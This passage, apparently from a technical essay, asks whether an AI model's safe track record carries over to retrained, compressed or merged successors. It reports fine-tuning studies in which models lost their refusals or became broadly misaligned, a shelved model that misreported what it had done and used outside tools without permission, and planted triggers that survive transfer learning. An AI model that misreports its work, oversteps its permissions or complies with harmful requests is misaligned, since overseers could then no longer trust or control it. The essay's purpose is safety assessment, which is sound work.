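The method is conservative only for the question the assessor used it to answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses a different worst prior to find the probability that software will complete its next m uses without failing. An assessor who reuses the worst prior from one question to answer another may be too optimistic.

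### Adding a second version

Suppose the car from the example, now called version A, has driven its 69 million miles, and the company updates it to version B. The assessor also needs the no-worse confidence φ, which is the probability, judged before testing B, that B fails no more often than A. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the same question for language models. Two earlier versions of a model have been used safely for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. The benchmark results are, in effect, the developer's evidence for φ.

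If φ = 1, all of A's miles count as B's, and B needs no testing of its own. With φ = 0.99, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles. With φ = 0.8, Zhao and colleagues report around 170 million, though their formula gives about 177 million. Either figure is well over twice what A needed, even though A's record was perfect and the assessor thinks B is probably at least as good.

The worst prior for φ = 0.8 shows why. It contains three possibilities:

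| Possibility | Before any driving | After A's 69 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both just meet the engineering goal | 70% | 74% |
| A and B both just miss the required rate | 10% | 5% |
| A is nearly perfect, but B just misses the required rate | 20% | 21% |

A's clean miles halve the probability that both versions are bad. But they are no evidence against A being nearly perfect and B being bad, because A would have had a clean record in that case too. So confidence that B is good enough rises only from 70% to 74%, and B's own driving has to bring it up to 95%. Confidence in A started at 90% because the assessor had direct reasons to think that A met the engineering goal. For B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A.

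The same formula gives a rough exchange rate between the two versions' miles, in millions:

| φ | B's miles if A has no record | B's miles after A's 69 million | Miles saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 79 | 19 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 194 | 177 | 17 |

At φ = 0.8, four miles driven by A replace about one mile of driving by B. Assessing B from scratch would take only 69 million miles, but the assessor would have to justify 90% confidence that B itself meets the engineering goal. The reasons for having that confidence in A may not hold for B after the update.

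More driving by A does not help much either. At φ = 0.8, the miles B needs never fall below about 161 million, however long A's record is. Past a certain point they increase, and if A had driven 10 billion miles without a fatality, B would need about 258 million. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. The longer A's record without a fatality, the more likely it is that A is nearly perfect, and in the worst-case prior a nearly perfect A always comes with a bad B.

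In 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found similarly modest savings for a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. In their example, the car has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. They set φ at 0.9 because the share of traffic scenarios that are adverse falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. They leave changes to the car's software for future work.

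### Unconditional improvement

A better record for A can, strangely, reduce confidence in B, and most engineers would not accept this as a description of their own beliefs. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues (2022) remove the paradox with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. They assume that B is no worse than A with probability φ, whatever A's true failure rate is. The worst-case prior can then no longer place all the probability that B is worse than A on the case in which A is nearly perfect.

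Suppose A's clean record is unlimited. After n clean trials of B, the confidence that B's failure rate is no higher than p is at least

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

This is the formula for an unchanged system, with φ in place of θ. With no new trials (n = 0), it equals φ. So even an unlimited record for the predecessor cannot guarantee more confidence in the successor than the assessor has that the change did no harm.

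The numbers are more manageable for the coding agent from the opening example. Suppose a trial is one task in a fresh session, and a failure is a task in which the agent destroys something it should have left alone. The developer wants 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the engineering goal is 1 in 1,000,000. Assume also that the chat model the agent came from has an unlimited clean record and, for now, that unconditional improvement holds.

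| φ | New clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.9 | about 7,500 |
| 0.8 | about 15,700 |
| 0.5 | about 29,700 |
| Classical test, ignoring the old record | about 30,000 |

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the agent is good enough, and it takes about 7,000 clean trials to double the odds. At φ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to double slightly more than once. At φ = 0.5, they start at 1 to 1 and have to double more than four times, so the chat model's unlimited record saves almost no trials compared with a classical test, although the two kinds of confidence do not mean quite the same thing. Below that, the method requires more trials than the classical test, about 38,300 at φ = 0.3.

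For a developer who already has a long record, good evidence about φ is therefore more useful than further clean use of the old model. Raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about 8,200 trials, while extending the old record cannot save any.

The theorem requires that both versions' records be free of failures and that the assessor have some confidence θ that each version meets the engineering goal, although θ drops out of the final formula. It also requires unconditional improvement, which is the hardest condition to meet. These figures are limits, so a finite record for A guarantees somewhat less, and the paper gives no formula for how much less.

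### Adding a safeguard versus retraining

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, by Salako, Strigini and Zhao, gives an example that meets this condition. Engineers take a safety system A and add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. The monitor can only add protection, so the combined system B fails only in situations where A would also have failed. B therefore cannot fail more often than A, however reliable A is. The remaining doubt is about mistakes in the design or the analysis. Engineers know from experience that an extra safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, so they can defend a high φ.

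A developer could do something similar with a coding agent by adding a separate program that blocks any command to delete files outside the project folder. If the model and its use stay the same, and blocking a command never causes damage, the new agent's destructive failures are a subset of the old one's.

Retraining changes a network's response to many inputs at once, so the new model may fail at some tasks that the old one handled correctly, even if it has fewer failures overall. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues do not discuss retraining, but they observe that a change intended to improve performance need not improve safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that even repairs to a machine learning system may just make its failure rate go up and down, with no clear downward trend.

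A developer might support φ with statistics. If 90 of its last 100 retrained models failed no more often than their predecessors, φ = 0.9 looks reasonable. But this figure averages over good and bad predecessors, and unconditional improvement requires the same φ for every possible quality of predecessor. That is unlikely for retraining. If the old model fails on one task in ten, most competent retraining will probably help. If it fails on one in a million, retraining can hardly improve it and could make it much worse. A long record without failures is evidence that the old model is of the second kind, so the relevant φ is probably lowest when the record is most impressive. The paradoxical results of the 2020 method may therefore describe retrained models better than the more favourable theorem does.

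A developer could retrain the model and keep a well-tested safeguard around it, but the safeguard may miss the new model's mistakes even if it caught the old one's. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without reference to the particular system it monitors.

### Can anyone trust the record itself?

All of these calculations assume that the trials were independent, that they were representative of future use, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Each of these assumptions is harder to justify for language models.

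In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) consider it reasonable to treat task outcomes as independent when each task gets a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. They say this assumption fails for long conversations and for agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones through memory and tools. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at step 3 may act on the misunderstanding for the next 200 steps. So 200 error-free steps in one session are not 200 independent trials, and may be closer to one.

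Doubt about independence can also limit what a clean record shows, however long it gets. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor assign some probability to successes and failures coming in runs. As clean trials accumulate, confidence in the software at first rises and then, in their baseline case, begins to fall. A very long clean record may mean that the software is excellent, but it may also mean that the tests were too easy or that failures went undetected. The exception is software that may have no faults at all. If an assessor is 70% confident that the software has none and assigns a 10% probability to successes coming in runs, the paper's formula implies that confidence levels off at about 87.5%. Nobody can realistically claim that a language model is free of faults, so even this ceiling is too high for one.

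The assumption about representative use matters because a model's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks it is given. Suppose a model makes a damaging mistake on 1 in 100,000 ordinary questions and on 1 in 100 requests to clean up a disk. If 1 request in 10,000 is for disk cleanup, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 90,000. If 1 request in 10 is for disk cleanup, the rate is about 1 in 1,000, even though the model's weights are the same. Benchmarks do not solve this, since their mix of questions may be quite different from what users ask.

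As for noticing failures, a rocket that breaks up is hard to miss, but a wrong answer in a chat may look just like a right one. Language models have no specification to compare their answers with, so what counts as a failure is partly a matter of opinion, and scoring can be inconsistent. The effect on the 3/n rule is easy to work out. If users notice and report only a fraction d of failures, and the reports are otherwise random, a record of n trials with no reports shows only that the failure rate is below about

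3 / (d × n)

If only one in ten failures is reported (d = 0.1), 30,000 trials without a report support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. For a consumer chat product, d may be far lower, and the developer probably does not know its value.

Even when someone notices a failure, the record may leave out what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry on or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They compared assessors who knew which kind of failure had occurred with assessors who knew only the total number of failures.

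Recording the type of each failure made no difference while the record was clean, but it could make an enormous difference after a single failure. In one comparison, a failure followed a clean run of about 900 billion decisions. An assessor who knew its type needed roughly 10 trillion further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who didn't would have asked for about a thousandth as many. In another version, the assessor could not rule out that a good monitor would practically never make one of the two kinds of error. One error of that kind then destroyed all confidence, and no amount of clean operation could restore it. An assessor who reasons cautiously from a record that doesn't distinguish types of failure can therefore still be far too optimistic.

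A language model can likewise fail in at least two ways, by refusing a harmless request or by helping with a harmful one. Users will complain about refusals, but somebody who got help with a harmful request has no reason to report it, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the more dangerous kind of failure. Refusals are also hard to score, for the same reason as the car monitor's decisions to brake. Once the car has braked, nobody can directly observe whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, usually by simulation.

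Salako and Muhammad do not model unnoticed or mislabeled failures, so their results may understate the problem for chat records. They also limit their results to the period between significant software updates and count further training as an update.

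## Is a retrained or merged model still the thing that was tested?

The value of an old record depends mostly on φ, the probability that the successor fails no more often than its predecessor. If a developer copies a model's weights and changes nothing, φ is practically 1, which is higher than any manufacturer can claim for two units of the same part. Almost any change to the model lowers φ, sometimes by a lot even when the change looks small.

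### Exact copies and the systems that run them

A developer can verify that a weights file was copied exactly by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from every bit of a file. Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different code, so if the codes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. No inspection of a physical part is this conclusive, and developers who use this check don't have to worry about bad batches as parts manufacturers do.

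The weights are only part of what produces an answer, though. The developer also needs chips, a program that does the multiplications on them, another that picks each word from the resulting probabilities, and a system that sends each request to a suitable server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in these other parts that made its Claude models' answers worse for several weeks.

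One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

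The third fault resembles the missile test IFT-10, where a subcontractor removed some foam that turned out to matter. Different parts of the calculation that picks each word ran at different precision and could give different results for which word was most probable, so the most probable word was sometimes dropped. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this fault appeared depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

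Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure, so a checksum of the weights would presumably not have detected them. Its evaluations also missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users noticed the faults first, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. A claim that a model is unchanged therefore has to cover the serving system as well as the weights. Engineers can check a new serving system against the old one's output, because the same weights should give nearly the same probabilities on any chip.

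Compression changes a model's stored weights. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.03 and 0.03. A 4-bit version has only 16 values to cover that range, spaced 0.004 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.002. For a weight of 0.01, that is a fifth of its value. Compressed models still tend to do nearly as well as the originals on benchmarks, because the rounding errors are mostly unrelated and largely cancel when the network adds up thousands of products.

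The remaining error matters more in long tasks than in short ones. Suppose compression changes one in every 1,000 words the model chooses. A 100-word chat answer has about a 10% chance of containing a changed word. In a coding agent's session of 10,000 words, at least one change is almost certain, and everything after it may differ. Most of these changes will be harmless, such as one synonym in place of another. Still, a year of good chat answers from the full model is weaker evidence about long sessions with the compressed one than about short chats with it.

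### Why retraining is not like changing a part

A flight computer's power supply connects to the rest of the computer through a plug with a specified voltage and current, so engineers who replace it can still rely on most of the other test results. A neural network has no such interface between its behaviors. The same weights help it answer a chemistry question, refuse a dangerous request and edit a program, and full fine-tuning can change all of those weights at every step.

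For a small update on one training example, the effect on some other behavior is roughly

change in the other behavior ≈ −step size × sum over all weights of (slope of the training error × slope of the other behavior)

The positive and negative products mostly cancel if the two slopes are unrelated, but if the slopes are even slightly related, billions of small products can add up to a large change. Training calculates only the slope of the training error, so a developer who does not measure the other behavior does not know how much it has changed.

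Small updates can make a model much less safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6% to 75%. They went through the examples five times in batches of 20, making 25 updates with a step size of 0.00005. The usual training software moves a weight by at most about one step size per update, so probably no weight moved by more than about 0.00125, which is less than the largest rounding error in the compression example.

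Rounding errors shift a model's weights in all directions, while training updates shift them toward a common objective. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how differently the two models behave, and a developer cannot treat it like the temperature margin of a flight unit.

### Refusals lost after harmless training

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models with one pass through ordinary datasets of instructions and answers, then gave them harmful requests. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers that received the worst of five harmfulness ratings rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The share rose in all five combinations of model and dataset that they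 tried. Some categories of request, including malware and fraud, were consistently more affected than others.

The models in that study are old, but later work has found the same effect in newer ones. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training an adapter, and gave some models extra safety training beforehand. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely, averaged over two training runs on Alpaca examples.

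| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, adapter | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Same, with 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Same, with 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |

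Few developers would ship the fully fine-tuned models. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The adapter results are probably more relevant to a competent developer. After 5,000 examples with an adapter, the Llama model answered 45% of the harmful requests unsafely but still scored 65% on MMLU, so an ordinary capability test would have shown little wrong.

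A better test result before retraining did not reliably predict a better result after it. The models with extra safety training had a perfect score before fine-tuning, but after full fine-tuning on 100 examples they did worse than the models that had started with a few failures. A third version, trained on about 10,000 safety examples, ended up better than the ordinary model for Llama and slightly worse for Qwen.

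Guo and colleagues found that choosing the training data carefully reduced the loss of safety in most cases, but not nearly enough. One popular explanation for the loss is that a few harmless-looking examples have gradients that conflict with safety. The researchers used two methods to pick the 100 examples with the least conflict, and the Llama models trained on them still answered between 53% and 71% of the harmful requests unsafely.

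Not every study finds such a loss. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters for four small models on five harmless datasets, with four settings each, and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes through the data and then improved. By the end, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, a 4-billion-weight model was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average.

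They also found that models trained to answer science questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests the same way. The automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a lone "B" gives no harmful help. Some of the safety losses reported in the literature may therefore be losses of coherence.

This probably does not explain all of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B with adapters trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusals during training, used the same model, dataset and type of adapter, and found a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data. Training settings, test questions and judges vary between studies, and nobody has settled which of these matters most. This literature can therefore be cited both for and against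 a high φ.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce behavior with no obvious connection to the training task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Training on secure code did not have this effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

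*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and also obtained it by training models on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, car maintenance and math. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This is a concern for the coding agent from the opening example, because any large collection of real programs contains subtle mistakes that nobody has found.

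It is still unclear how common the effect is. The best-known figure for GPT-4o is about 20% misaligned answers, but it came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report both figures in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which repeats the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained two versions of each open model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared their scores on a ten-point alignment scale. The effect appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only two of the open models, both with over 200 billion weights.

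Their most useful finding for developers is that the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so the developer could keep an earlier checkpoint. On average, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had 93% of the new skill. Stopping early worked much less well for training on reckless medical advice. All 12 models they tested became misaligned, and no checkpoint kept at least 90% of the skill without misalignment. A developer who stops early also relies on alignment tests at each checkpoint, which are tests of the new model.

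Domingues and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with eight open models and 13 training datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the training subject. For each kind they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 1 means the model misbehaves in every answer after training.

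The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points of general capability, so part of its shift may be worse answers. In the Qwen model, the adapter reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of the 64 layers, so training may have changed this model less than the others. The two newest models had the smallest average shifts, but one of them, Gemma-4-31B, had a shift of 0.425 for deception despite an average of 0.079.

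For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, and the shifts were near zero. This is probably the best evidence that light, harmless fine-tuning can leave a model's behavior mostly intact. They may have found so little damage because they used adapters, one pass through the data and a smaller step size than Guo and colleagues.

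A single score can miss changes in a retrained model's behavior. Domingues and colleagues compared their results with scores on the eight questions from the original study, and those scores tracked the overall amount of change fairly well. But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior, most often deception. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, even though their discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

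*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is real but more brittle than earlier work implies. A few good examples at first seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behavior. This brittleness is reassuring about how often the effect occurs in practice, but it is bad for φ, because if something as minor as answer length can change the outcome, a developer's experience with one fine-tune may not apply to the next.

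Fixes for misalignment can also be incomplete even when they appear to work. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o's misalignment returned after common fixes when the prompt looked like a coding task.

### The same training twice

Two training runs with the same model, data and settings can give different results if their random seeds differ. The seed is a number, usually picked arbitrarily by the developer, that determines such things as the order of the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model with two seeds. Two models showed misalignment with both seeds, and three more showed it with only one.

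Llama-3.1-70B lost about 1 point on the alignment scale in one run, which was not statistically significant, and about 2 points in the other. Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, but the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The model had learned 97% of the task by step 24 but only 75% by step 12. A developer who relied on the first run to conclude that step 24 was safe would have been wrong about the second run.

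Repeating the training recipe does not reproduce the tested model. In aerospace, two units from the same drawings and production line are usually similar enough to share a qualification, and engineers run acceptance tests on each to catch the exceptions. For a network, the developer should keep the tested weights and treat the result of any repeated training as a new model. Two seeds per model are too few to estimate how much results vary, and Domingues and colleagues used only one, so some of the differences between their models may be due to chance. The effect of the seed on a whole pretraining run is harder to study because few organizations can afford to repeat one just to compare.

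### Improved on average, worse on some tasks

Developers usually retrain a model to make it better, and often it does get better on average. Researchers call each task that it newly fails a negative flip, a term that *FlipGuard* (2024) traces to work on image classification. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the rate as

negative flip rate = tasks the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / tasks the old model got right

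Suppose the old model solves 80 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 85. The old model may have solved none, some or all of the 15 tasks that the new one fails. From the two averages alone, we can therefore tell only that the negative flip rate is between 0 and 15/80, or about 19%.

*MUSCLE* (2024) measured flips between versions of base models, such as from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and found that the highest rate was above 60%. Some of this is due to strict counting, since even a small drop in score on a summarization task could count as a flip. Flips were more common when the new version improved less on average. As the title of the 2026 paper indicates, no single signal reliably predicts which answers will flip, so the developer has to run the tasks and compare the answers.

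This matters for φ, which refers to failures in actual use. If the flips fall on tasks that are rare in the benchmark but common in the product, the new model can score higher on the benchmark and still fail more often in use. For example, a coding agent that writes better programs but has started to mishandle file deletion is worse for many users.

OpenAI found something similar in September 2026. It had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the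 Bar'*).

The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

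GPT-6 Astra had been public for only a few weeks, so it had little track record. A longer one would not have helped, because OpenAI found the regressions by testing the new model. It is unclear how much of the old model's weights the new one kept, so the case is better evidence about successors in general than about fine-tuning. A model's false reports also make its future track record less reliable, since users are less likely to notice a failure that the model reports as a success.

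### What stays the same

Fine-tuned models usually stay close to their base in weight space, and adapters limit the change by design. A block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of the size that Guo and colleagues used adds two thin blocks with 262,144 numbers in total, about 1.6% as many, and can alter the original block's output in only 32 of 4,096 independent directions. This fits their finding that adapters did much less damage than full fine-tuning after 100 examples, although the protection weakened after 5,000.

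The best evidence that a retrained model retains part of the original comes from inside models that have stopped refusing. Guo and colleagues examined the Llama model's internal signals layer by layer. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing a harmful request still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original margin in favor of refusal. The title of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same pattern.

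Repair was correspondingly easy. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without more training, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 86% to 35% in one Llama model and from 60% to 2% in another. A model that had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests would hardly recover this easily.

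This continuity is of limited use for a heritage argument because users get the model's answers, not its internal signals. It does suggest that a developer can easily restore some lost behavior after noticing the loss. But a score of 0% on one list of harmful requests does not show whether the restored behavior is as dependable as the original.

Some researchers picture a "safe basin", a region of weight settings in which a model keeps its safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes this idea and adds that further training can push the model out of the basin when the best weights for the new task differ from the best weights for safety. If developers could measure the distance to the edge, they would have something like an aerospace margin, and might set a rule such as requalifying the model when half the margin is gone. But they would have to measure the distance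 in the direction the training takes, and the basin may be much narrower in some directions than in others. The results for full fine-tuning suggest that 25 small updates can be enough to push a model out.

### Merging

Besides taking a weighted average, developers can merge models by adding task vectors, an approach known as task arithmetic. A task vector is the difference that fine-tuning made:

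task vector of A = weights of A − weights of the base model

To combine the skills of A and B, the developer adds their task vectors to the base, each multiplied by a chosen factor:

merged weights = base + λ₁ × (A − base) + λ₂ × (B − base)

If both factors are ½, the base cancels out and the result is the plain average of A and B. If both are 1, the merged model gets both changes in full. A negative factor subtracts a change, which developers may try in order to remove a behavior.

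Merging works mainly between models with a common ancestor, because a weight's position has no meaning by itself. For example, a tiny network might take two inputs, x and y, calculate two intermediate results, and add them using a different output weight for each.

| Network | First result | Second result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | 2 × first + 6 × second = 2x + 6y |
| B | y | x | 6 × first + 2 × second = 2x + 6y |
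| Average of A and B | (x + y) / 2 | (x + y) / 2 | 4 × first + 4 × second = 4x + 4y |

Two networks can give the same answer to every input and differ only in the order of their intermediate results. Averaging their weights can produce a network that gives different answers from both. Separate pretraining runs put intermediate results in an arbitrary order, so averaging two unrelated networks usually gives nonsense. Models fine-tuned from the same base inherit its order, and light fine-tuning does not change the weights enough to disturb it.

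Even when a merge works, its behavior need not lie halfway between its parents' behavior. Guo and colleagues measured refusal by a margin, the strength of the leading refusal word minus that of the leading compliance word. Suppose parent A has a margin of +2 on some harmful request and refuses, while parent B has a margin of −3 and complies. If margins averaged, the merge would have a margin of −0.5 and would comply, as B does. Margins in a real network do not simply average, so a merge of two parents that both refuse may not refuse.

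Merging can also restore safety. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing safety losses in fine-tuned models, cites one method that restores safety by task arithmetic and another that merges selected layers. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, corrects adapters using the difference between a model's weights with and without alignment training, much like a task vector for safety. Because combining weights can strengthen or weaken safety, the developer has to test each resulting model.

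The closest aerospace practice to merging models is interpolation within a family of designs. If brackets 4 mm and 8 mm thick have both passed a strength test, engineers may be able to argue that a 6 mm bracket would pass too, because only the thickness differs and they know how it affects strength. Averaging the drawings of two different flight computers would be pointless, because each component value would be halfway between values that engineers chose for different circuits.

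A merged model has no record of its own, so the developer has to decide which parent counts as the predecessor before calculating φ. Suppose the merged model has an 80% chance of being no worse than A and an 80% chance of being no worse than B. The chance that it is no worse than either parent is between 60% and 80%, depending on how much the two possibilities overlap. If the developer claims that the merged model is as good as both parents, adding a second parent can therefore lower the confidence they may claim, even if that parent has a good record.

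### How high a φ does the evidence support?

None of these studies estimated φ, but some allow a crude count of how often a retrained model was no worse than its predecessor. The count covers only one type of failure, unsafe answers to harmful requests. Guo and colleagues ran experiments on Alpaca with two model families and three levels of prior safety training. Full fine-tuning made the model worse in all 12 cases, and adapters trained on 5,000 examples made it worse in all six. Adapters trained on 100 examples made it worse in four of six, though those four had started at 0% unsafe answers and could not have improved. Qi and colleagues found that the model became less safe in all five cases. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, three of four models ended up about as safe as before or safer.

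These counts would put φ anywhere from near 0 to about 0.75, too wide a range to help an assessor. The experiments also were not a sample of what developers do, and most included no effort to preserve safety. A developer who mixes in safety examples, uses a small step size and tests several checkpoints should do better. The ranking below is partly a judgment, especially toward the bottom.

| Form of reuse | φ that the evidence supports |
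|---|---|
| Exact copy on the same serving system | Practically 1 |
| Same weights on new chips or serving software | High if engineers compare outputs directly; no number |
| Compressed weights | Probably fairly high for mild compression, lower for long agent sessions; no number |
| Adapter trained lightly on harmless data | Disputed; near-zero shifts in Domingues and colleagues, losses in some other studies |
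| Adapter trained on thousands of examples, or full fine-tuning | Low for refusals unless the developer tests and repairs them |
| Fine-tuning on narrow data with hidden errors | Low for some models and hard to predict from one run to the next |
| Merge of models with a common base | No number, and no single predecessor to compare with |
| Continued pretraining followed by new safety training | No number; most of the tested behavior comes from training that the developer has to repeat |
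| Distillation into new weights | No number; no weights carry over |

A predecessor's record saves almost no testing once φ falls to 0.5. On present evidence, a developer who has fine-tuned a model and checked only its average benchmark score cannot justify a φ much above 0.5. The developer can raise φ by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same tasks and comparing each kind of failure separately, using more than one training seed if the budget allows.

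## Which flaws pass from model to model unnoticed?

Running a retrained model alongside its predecessor can show what the retraining disturbed, but not a flaw that both models share. Such a flaw does not lower φ either, because it does not make the successor worse than its predecessor. It becomes a problem when the new use triggers it more often than the old use did.

Reused flight software can also carry flaws unnoticed. The alignment function left over in Ariane 5 had a fault that no Ariane 4 flight could trigger, so nobody had a reason to fix it. Similarly, a behavior that never occurs during a network's training affects neither the measured error nor the reward, so training doesn't directly correct it. Dormant code stays the same, but a dormant behavior in a network may weaken or strengthen by accident when training changes weights it shares with other behaviors.

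### Biases inherited from a base model

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a simple case in which a flaw provably survives. A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Each training update is then a multiple of the input:

change in weights = step size × (correct answer − prediction) × input

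Suppose a classifier has weights 2 and 3 from earlier training, and the second input is 0 in all the new training data. The update to the second weight is always zero, so that weight stays at 3 however long the training lasts. If the second input is nonzero later, the old weight affects the answer as it did before.

Image classifiers show a similar but less clear-cut pattern. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and trained base models on the result. They then adapted these models to other tasks, using images without yellow squares. The adapted models still misclassified test images with an added square more often than models adapted from a clean base did. Retraining the whole network instead of only the last layer weakened the effect but did not remove it. Adding the square to a small percentage of the photographs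 was enough to cause the effect.

Ordinary ImageNet models have such biases without anyone planting them. For instance, they associate yellow circles with tennis balls, and they still did after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with no tennis balls. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not have the association.

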